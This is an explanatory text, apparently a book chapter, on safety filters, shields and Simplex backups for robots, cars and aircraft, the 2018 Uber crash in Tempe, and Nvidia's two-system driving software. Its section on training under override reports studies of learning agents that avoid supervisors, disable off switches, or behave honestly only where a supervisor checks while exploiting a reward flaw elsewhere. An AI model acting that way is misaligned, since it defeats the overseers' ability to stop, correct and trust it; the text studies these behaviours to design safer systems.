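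Strict ranking is slow to compute, because the planner has to solve one optimization per level and then another for performance, many times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses a single optimization with squared penalties instead. It sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalizes violations in the higher tiers much more heavily. In 150 simulated scenarios, a typical plan took 28 milliseconds to compute. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint in this design, so a large enough gain in comfort could in principle outweigh a small safety violation.

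*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proves that squared penalties never reproduce a strict ranking exactly, whatever their weights, if obeying a rule requires the car to give something up. Plain penalties can, and the right weights were often nearly equal, instead of the 100 to 10 to 1 that engineers had been using. However, weights that were right at one moment were typically wrong by the next planning step, a fraction of a second later. The paper therefore suggests monitoring the fast method and returning to the full sequence of optimizations when the fast method may be wrong, although the monitor missed some errors.

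### Shields for discrete actions

A safety filter can't make a small correction to a command like "go forward" when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Designers can instead use a *shield*, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a shield automatically from a formal version of the rule and a simplified model of the environment.

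Suppose the delivery robot must never run out of charge away from its charger. Every action, including staying put, uses one unit of charge. The robot has four units left, and the charger is three steps behind it.

| Action | Charge left | Steps to charger | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3 | 4 | Blocks |
| Stay | 3 | 3 | Allows |
| Back | 3 | 2 | Allows |

Going forward wouldn't empty the robot's battery immediately, but no later action could then keep it from running out. If the robot stays put, the shield will allow only "back" at the next step. To find actions like going forward, the designers' program works out in advance which states still have a safe way to continue. These states resemble the recoverable region in Simplex.

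Like a Simplex decision module, a shield needs no information about how the agent makes its choices. In all the experiments in the 2017 paper, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. However, corrections can also distort what an agent learns. The main drawback is that a shield needs a model of which actions are unsafe. If the robot's battery drains faster in the cold and the model omits this, the shield may allow one step too many. When outcomes depend on chance, a shield that blocks every risk may leave the agent with nothing to do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with guarantees about the probability of staying safe.

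### Reading a log of corrections

A filter checks a module's command against the constraints, so it can record conflicts between them with little overhead. For the robot stuck behind the obstacle, a log of executed commands contains only zeros, as it would for a robot with nothing to do. A log of corrections shows a command of 4.5 m/s and a correction of −4.5 m/s at every step. The deadlock signal in *FORMULA* could alert overseers as well as the robot.

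The number of corrections is a poor measure of a module's safety. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that how often a filter intervenes also depends on the filter's design. When the robot is at 8 metres, the filter corrects a 5 m/s command if α is 1 but not if α is 3, although the module is the same. Overseers can compare two modules fairly only if both ran behind the same filter in similar situations.

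In Guardrails, the weight λ measures how close the aircraft is to a limit, so λ alone doesn't show how much the filter changes the pilot's command. If the pilot and the backup command the same turn, λ may be close to 1 while the filter changes nothing. The size of the correction is λ times the difference between the two commands, so a useful log needs λ and both commands.

Engineers need a separate record of soft-constraint violations, since the filter may violate a soft constraint without making any visible correction. The four-tier planner by Hajieghrary and colleagues records how far the car violates each rule in every planning cycle. In the example with the van and the lorry, this record would show that the car gave up the rear gap to keep the front one.

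A log of corrections covers only the constraints written into the filter. In some of the Guardrails tests, the jet lost speed rapidly. The filter had no limits on airspeed, pitch or the angle of the wings to the airflow, so an overseer watching its corrections would have had no warning.

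## Training under override: how a learning module responds to being corrected

A safety filter or a Simplex backup can protect a machine without information about how its main module works. But if that module is still learning, each override also affects what it learns. The module may learn to propose safer actions. It may also learn to rely on the safeguard or to avoid situations where a supervisor would stop it.

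### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, once the backup controller takes over, it keeps control until somebody re-enables the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for handing control back to the advanced controller, here a neural network, and a way to retrain it.

While the backup runs the machine, the network keeps proposing actions. A program simulates one step of each proposed action, which the machine never carries out, and uses the result as a training example. If the action would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region, the example carries a large penalty.

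The condition for handing control back has to be stricter than the opposite of the takeover condition, or control could bounce between the two controllers. One of the test systems was a simulated rover that needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 m/s and must stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, with 0.01 metres allowed for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least this far away:

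5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres

The first term is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps of 0.1 seconds, so the backup will not have to take over again for at least four steps. For two other systems, a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the decision module simulates the network's behaviour for ten steps and returns control to the network if the backup would not have to take over again in that time. Neither rule affects safety, because the decision module still checks every action.

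Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 runs and drove for about 71,000 steps, each producing one retraining update. They then tested the retrained network without its backup on 1,000 starting points and compared it with a network that had received additional ordinary training instead.

| Network | Entered a takeover state | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
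|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 71,000 updates during takeovers | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining worked better because it concentrated on states near the edge of the recoverable region, where the network made its mistakes. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the test doesn't show how much the retraining would help in a new environment. The network still needed its backup in 8 of 1,000 runs.

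The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Its backup can only switch off the pump, since nothing can remove insulin already given. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it proposed none. The undertrained pendulum network failed in 976 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterward.

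### Which action gets the credit?

These results depend on what the training examples contain. In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous proposal with the backup's action and trained the network on the replacement. With either of two learning algorithms, the trained network proposed a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own dangerous proposals completed all 500 steps of every run.

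Suppose the delivery robot is at a kerb and a car is coming. Going earns a reward of −10 and waiting earns 1. A safeguard changes some or all of the module's "go" proposals to "wait". The training program can credit the reward either to the action the module proposed or to the action the robot took.

| "Go" proposals blocked | Credit to proposal: go | Credit to proposal: wait | Credit to action taken: go | Credit to action taken: wait |
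|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.1 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 | no data | 1 |

When the reward is credited to the module's proposal, even if the safeguard overrides it, the module learns less from a safeguard that blocks more often. If waiting earns 1 and going earns −10, and the safeguard blocks 90 percent of "go" proposals, their average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. If it blocks all of them, proposing "go" earns the same reward as waiting, and the robot might drive into the road once somebody removes the safeguard. A penalty of 1 for each override would lower the value of these blocked proposals to 0, so the module would learn to wait.

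When the module credits the outcome to the action taken, it learns the true value of going as long as some attempts get through. If none do, its estimate for going never changes, so a module that started with an estimate of 5 would keep proposing "go" forever. The pendulum networks trained on replacements probably failed for a similar reason, since their training data never included examples of their own mistakes. Neural Simplex supplies such examples by simulating what each proposal would have done, so it needs a reasonably accurate model of the machine.

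### Agents that need their safeguard

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out whether the agents would come to depend on an override. The agents either balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 m/s, while obeying a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer.

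The researchers tested a Simplex switch to a backup and a barrier filter as overrides. Each had an *explicit* version, which uses a safe set defined in advance, and an *implicit* version, which simulates the backup to check whether a state is safe. The researchers also varied the training examples and used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. They trained ten agents in each setup and tested each agent 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

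These are the results for PPO agents in two-dimensional docking, using the implicit Simplex override:

| Training | Docked with override | Docked without | Steps with a violation, without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No override, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Override, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Override, penalty for each override | 73% | 46% | 148 |
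| Override, trained on the replacement action | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on an override, and that penalizing them for triggering it makes this less likely. Chance also matters, since some agents became dependent while others with the same training setup did not.

The agents in the first row of the table had never trained with an override, but they also did much worse without one, because nothing in their training had discouraged speeding. Doing worse without the override therefore shows that an agent needs it, but not that training with it caused the need.

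How much agents depended on the override also varied with its type. With the explicit Simplex version and a penalty, agents docked in 88 percent of runs with the override and 89 percent without it, and averaged about one violation per run. Agents trained with the explicit filter and a penalty did worse when the filter was removed: their success rate fell from 93 to 80 percent, and they broke the limits on 153 steps per run. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that Simplex is better for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore.

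The size of the penalty may matter too. In the docking tasks, an agent lost 0.001 for each step on which the override intervened, whereas agents trained without an override lost at least 0.1 for each step of speeding. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties for future work.

Dependence was rarer on the pendulum. The clear exception was the PPO agents trained on the replacement action, which lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps without the override. The paper also reports less dependence with SAC than with PPO, but the SAC agents rarely docked even with an override, so the docking tests are weak evidence for that difference.

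A later robotics study, *CBF-RL* (2025), found a similar pattern. Policies trained with only a barrier filter did well with the filter running and much worse without it. Policies that also had a safety term in their reward could still reach the goal without the filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers did worse on three simulated machines without the override and its penalty. The comparison removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

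Other researchers intend the filter to stay on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety constraints. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots keep the same filter during training and after deployment, and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the main module's reward, so safety affects the module's learning only through the filter.

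This division of labour lets the main module concentrate on its task, but a module that relies on a filter may be dangerous if the filter fails, as the F-16's collision system did in South Korea. Even a working filter may be imperfect. *FAITH* learns its filter from data, and the paper notes that its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the learned version.

### Modules that ignore being stopped

If an agent loses reward when a human supervisor presses its stop button, it may learn to avoid the supervisor. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a way for an agent to avoid learning either to prevent interruptions or to seek them. The idea is that interruptions during training should not change the policy the agent eventually learns.

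Suppose a robot can work in either of two rooms. A job in the first room earns 3, but a supervisor stops the robot half the time, and then it earns nothing. A job in the second room earns 2, and nobody interrupts. If the robot counts the interruptions, the first room is worth 1.5 on average, and the robot learns to work in the second room, where nobody stops it. If it ignores them, the first room is worth 3, and the robot keeps working there.

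Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so. Q-learning assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action in the next state. That assumption left Pac-Boy's player stuck, but here it is useful because it makes the robot ignore the supervisor's influence.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent whose decisions can be overridden generally earns less reward if it ignores how the override works. An algorithm that searches directly for the highest reward therefore tends to take the override into account.

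Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out which algorithms do this. They add one element to the usual model of reinforcement learning, a rule that gives the probability of each action *taken* given the agent's policy and the current state. The rule can represent a safety filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. They compare four algorithms:

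- *Q-learning* ignores the changes to its actions.
- *Virtual Sarsa*, which updates its values using the next action its policy would choose, also ignores them.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the next action actually taken, allows for future changes but ignores any change to the current action.
- *Evolution strategies*, which try out many policies and keep the ones that earn most, adapt fully.

In one experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The honest option earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in either setting. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

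| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The agent trained by evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns that the reward is flawed. With evolution strategies, the conflict between the agent's reward and the supervisor's wishes is hidden.

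Ignoring changes to its actions does not always make an agent safer. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can get the better behaviour in both cases by using Q-learning and changing which action it records. If it records the action it chose *before* the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. When the supervisor interrupts, it should record the action actually taken.

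This helps explain why SAC, which is related to Q-learning, didn't automatically ignore the overrides in the docking experiments. In most setups, Hamilton and colleagues recorded the action the agent proposed, which made the override part of the agent's environment.

The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa also assume that the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. A safeguard that always blocks an action breaks the second assumption, as in the last row of the kerb example. Q-learning then can't learn the true value of that action, although it can still learn correct values when a supervisor interrupts only sometimes.

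### When the safeguard prevents recovery

A safeguard can also stop a competent module from completing its task. In three-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with a penalty for violations but no override docked in 80 percent of runs on their own. When Hamilton and colleagues added the implicit filter, it intervened at every step and the success rate fell to 3 percent.

The problem is harder with a controller that adapts to faults. Suppose one of a spacecraft's thrusters starts pushing the wrong way. The controller's first corrections make the error worse, and it needs to observe that effect to identify the fault. A safeguard that takes over as soon as the error grows would interrupt the controller before it could adapt. If the safeguard is *latching*, meaning it keeps control once it takes over, the controller can never finish adapting.

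*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tested an adaptive controller in a spacecraft simulator. Within the range of faults covered in training, the controller recovered from 97.8 percent of faults that reversed an actuator, such as a thruster, and 94.4 percent of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that didn't allow for faults recovered from none. However, a latching safeguard, which stays on once triggered, could suppress the adaptive controller.

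Shojaei's solution combines a *recovery deadline* with a rule for engaging the safeguard that gives the controller time to adapt. The safeguard takes over if the controller hasn't recovered by the deadline. The deadline is set by *split conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calculates limits from examples kept out of training. For instance, engineers could time 99 successful recoveries and set the deadline at the 95th shortest. A new recovery of the same kind would then miss the deadline at most 5 percent of the time. In Shojaei's tests, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the safeguard still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

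A deadline of this kind limits how often the safeguard interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but it doesn't ensure that the spacecraft can survive the wait. If a spin could become too fast within 20 seconds for the backup to stop it, a 30-second deadline would be too late, even if it were based on accurate predictions of recovery times.

The statistical guarantee also requires new faults to resemble the ones used to set the deadline. Outside the range covered in training, even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57 to 67 percent of the time. A deadline based on familiar faults might be too short for some of these recoveries and needlessly long when the controller can't recover.

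### Counting overrides

Engineers often hope for fewer overrides as a module learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car early in training and fewer later, as the learning module began to propose safer paths. In the artificial pancreas, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network retrained only during takeovers, so it did not change during those later runs. If those runs were a fair sample of the conditions the network would face, its takeover rate was below about 1 in 3,200 runs, with 95 percent confidence.

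The number of overrides can fall even when the module has not become any safer. The situations may have become easier, the module may have learned to avoid a supervisor, or somebody may have changed the safeguard. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

Even with the same safeguard and the same task, the number of overrides may not show how the module would behave alone. Hamilton and colleagues' results for two-dimensional docking with the explicit filter include two groups of PPO agents:

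| Training | Overrides per run, filter on | Steps with a violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for violations | 135 | 1 |
| Filter, penalty for each override | 199 | 153 |

The second group triggered about 1.5 times as many overrides as the first, but without the filter it broke the limits over 100 times as often. Most of the corrections to the first group were unnecessary, while the second group needed the filter. In three-dimensional docking with the explicit Simplex override, one group triggered no overrides but averaged about one violation per run when the override was off.

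To find out whether a module has become safer, engineers can save copies of it during training and run each copy in a simulator, without the safeguard and from the same starting points. Phan and colleagues tested their rover this way. Where no good simulator exists, engineers can compare old and new versions with the same safeguard in place. That would show whether the module proposes fewer actions that the safeguard rejects, but not what would happen if the safeguard failed.

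## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: two braking systems, one switched off

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. Both Volvo's original equipment and Uber's system could brake automatically, but Volvo's automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's system was designed to hold back in an emergency and leave the response to an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

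### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
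| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or in the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
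| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds before the impact, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without a record of her movement, it predicted her path from the new class alone. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

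These were failures of perception and prediction. Once the car detected the danger, its response depended on two earlier decisions about which system or person should control the brakes.

### Why Volvo's brakes were off

The XC90 came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to set this up, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

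Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for switching off one of the systems. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for deciding which command took priority if both systems tried to brake. The companies avoided the need for arbitration by leaving only one automatic system connected.

Volvo later simulated how its equipment would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not react, the simulated car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

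These results may be optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. They are also hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB lists for the system. It could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that moment, and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. However, a test by Thatcham Research, an independent British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the results some support. It recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

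The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of protection. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

### One second without braking

Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s².

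When the system detected an emergency, it began what Uber called *action suppression*:

1. For one second, the system held back its planned braking while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but no alert sounded.
2. If the danger remained and the car could still avoid a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
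3. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually.

As a result, the car braked hard when that would prevent a crash, but not when it would only make one less severe.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, and needless hard braking could have caused more such collisions. The F-16's ground collision system also has to avoid needless interventions, but it waits only while a recovery is still possible. Uber's delay began when the car already needed to brake harder or more abruptly than its limits allowed.

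Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Stopping from 43.2 mph at 7 m/s² takes nearly 27 metres, so Uber's system could not have stopped in time even if its brakes had come on instantly. Braking could still have reduced the force of the impact, but the car covered about 19 of those 22 metres while the system suppressed braking.

UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* estimates that braking throughout the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because with deceleration building up at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

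### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about a second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

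The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. It cited two other contributing factors, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

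In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the cause. Green argues that anyone would lose vigilance after 72 uneventful trips round the same route, and that the term "automation complacency" implies that the fault lies in the person's mind. The NTSB report partly supports this, citing research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when failures are rare. But the operator also deliberately broke Uber's rules by watching television.

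Uber could have discovered the problem through its cars' operator-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car about five months before the crash. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions.

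### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. An internal audit had recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

After the crash, Uber left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on while its own system drove. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system took priority, depending on the circumstances, when both commanded emergency braking. These changes solved both of the problems that had originally led to Volvo's system being switched off. Cars with two complete driving systems also need a way to arbitrate between them.

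Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. The new software could brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

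Uber reran the crash data through the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. It also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. That is encouraging, but the tests took place at 25 mph or less, and the car in Tempe was travelling at nearly 45 mph. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired the division.

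### Features that work alone but not together

The conflict over the brakes is an example of feature interaction, in which two features work as intended alone but conflict when combined. The organ drone had the same problem. Volvo's emergency braking worked in an ordinary XC90, and Uber's system could control the brakes when it was the only one sending commands. Testing either one alone would not have revealed that the brake module had no way to choose between them.

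Uber and Volvo kept the two braking systems from interfering with each other by switching off Volvo's automatic braking. Uber also suppressed its own system's braking to prevent false alarms, and removed the second operator because a simpler tablet seemed to make that person unnecessary. A reviewer who considered each decision separately might have accepted all three, but together they left one person as the only protection in an emergency. The NTSB similarly says that suppression may be reasonable from a technical perspective but reduced safety when the car had so few other safeguards.

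Interactions are hard to find in cars because so many features depend on one another. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017) analysed the software design of a real vehicle in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* and found that at least 85 percent of its features were linked in this way. The developers wanted more precise descriptions of the interactions to work out what a change to one feature would affect.

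The most direct method is to compare what the features are supposed to do. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) explains that engineers often check features in pairs, looking for shared resources, incompatible goals and conflicting assumptions. Software can do some of this work if the specifications are machine-readable. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical.

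Specifications may also be missing or out of date. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) reports that this is true of most highly configurable software, and proposes using machine learning to identify unwanted combinations of features. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) instead looks for the features that cause a fault. A set of features is a candidate for an interaction if the fault is certain to occur with that set and changing any one of the features removes that certainty.

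Little public evidence shows how many conflicts these methods catch in production cars. In the Tempe car, a pairwise check would probably have found that two systems could command the same brakes. It would have found the radar interference only if the specifications included the frequencies. Such checks might still have missed that three separate safety decisions relied on the same operator.

Finding a conflict also doesn't resolve it. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* suggests writing a priority rule for the system to apply while it runs. Uber and Volvo eventually did this for the brakes, but before the crash they had settled the conflict in advance by switching off Volvo's system.

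### What the operator could see

Uber's design relied on the operator to recognise an emergency, but while the system suppressed braking, it gave no sign that it had detected one. According to the NTSB's report, the only alarm came one second after suppression began, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states instead that the car alerted the operator when suppression began.

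The operator was supposed to intervene only if the danger was real and leave false alarms to the system, but had to judge whether an alarm was false without knowing there was one. The second that Uber set aside for the operator also began too late, about 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake fully about 2 seconds or more before impact to stop in time.

Even an operator who knew from training that Volvo's automatic braking system was off could not have seen what difference this made. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, but with it off, the operator heard no warning, just as on a stretch of road with no hazard.

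The car's records also showed little of the conflict. KQED quotes the NTSB's preliminary findings that Uber's system was operating normally and had produced no fault or diagnostic messages. Uber's data did show when suppression began and ended, so investigators could reconstruct that decision. But the module that would have recorded the actions of Volvo's safety systems had no data on them because they were off. Investigators had to use simulations and track tests to estimate what Volvo's system would have done.

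## Nvidia's two driving systems in one car: switching on confidence

In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two complete driving systems side by side, a large AI model and a more conventional program. A third component, which Huang called a "policy and safety evaluator", chooses which one drives based on confidence. The companies behind the Tempe car had no rule for choosing between two systems, so they switched one off.

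### What Huang announced

Nvidia trained the AI model, Alpamayo, end to end, so a single model turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. Its training data included human driving, computer-generated driving and hundreds of thousands of carefully labelled examples. Alpamayo outputs a path for the car, along with a description of what it is about to do and why.

The second system, which Nvidia calls the classical stack, works in separate steps (perception, prediction and planning), so engineers can trace how it reached a decision. Huang said it took six or seven years to build. The car includes it because nobody can list the situations that Alpamayo handles badly. "We don't know what it can't do," Huang said in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview*.

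Rev's keynote transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), contains the fullest description of the evaluator. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator is "very confident" that the car can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, control returns to the classical stack, which Huang called a "simpler, safer guardrail system".

This rule may work against one of Alpamayo's main purposes. Huang presented the model's reasoning as a way to handle rare situations that no training set could cover. But confidence is likely to be lowest in those situations, and the car would then fall back on the simpler system.

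### What is on the road

The CLA is already on sale with some of Nvidia's active safety features. MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the system that drives from one address to another, is behind the schedule Huang gave, which had it arriving in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 and in Europe in the second. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) reports that selected owners in California will get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the country will follow in spring 2027. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) reports that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are also due to get it at the end of 2026.

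Chinese customers can already use a system with the same name, but according to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, the company developed that version with a different partner, Momenta. That version's record is therefore little evidence of how well Nvidia's evaluator works.

In every market this is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Hogan writes in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that the driver must also keep a hand on the wheel in cities, though the car often went about five minutes without a reminder. Nvidia also plans a robotaxi version of the Mercedes S-Class, which would have no driver to correct the evaluator's mistakes.

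Official safety results so far do not specifically cover the evaluator. Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but its driver-assistance tests cover functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. Nvidia reports that the software passed an assessment by the testing company TÜV Rheinland against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems, but Nvidia's account of the assessment does not mention the evaluator.

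Test drives can't fill this gap. During La Rocco's ride through Berlin, the car turned right a little too briskly and a cyclist had to swerve around it. A passenger could not tell which system had planned the turn, or whether the other would have waited.

### Four accounts of one arbiter

Neither Huang nor Nvidia's published diagram specifies what the evaluator measures or how low confidence must fall before it switches. Even the type of arbiter is unclear:

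- Huang described a switch that depends on confidence.
- The diagram, from Nvidia (2025), includes a check for "anomalies and uncertainty" and a set of safety guardrails. The result is either a "validated" plan from the AI model or a fallback plan.
- RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), which summarizes an Nvidia demonstration, reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of two paths, usually the AI model's.
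- Hogan describes fixed rules, such as stopping at stop signs, that limit what Alpamayo can do. This would make the classical layer a safety filter.

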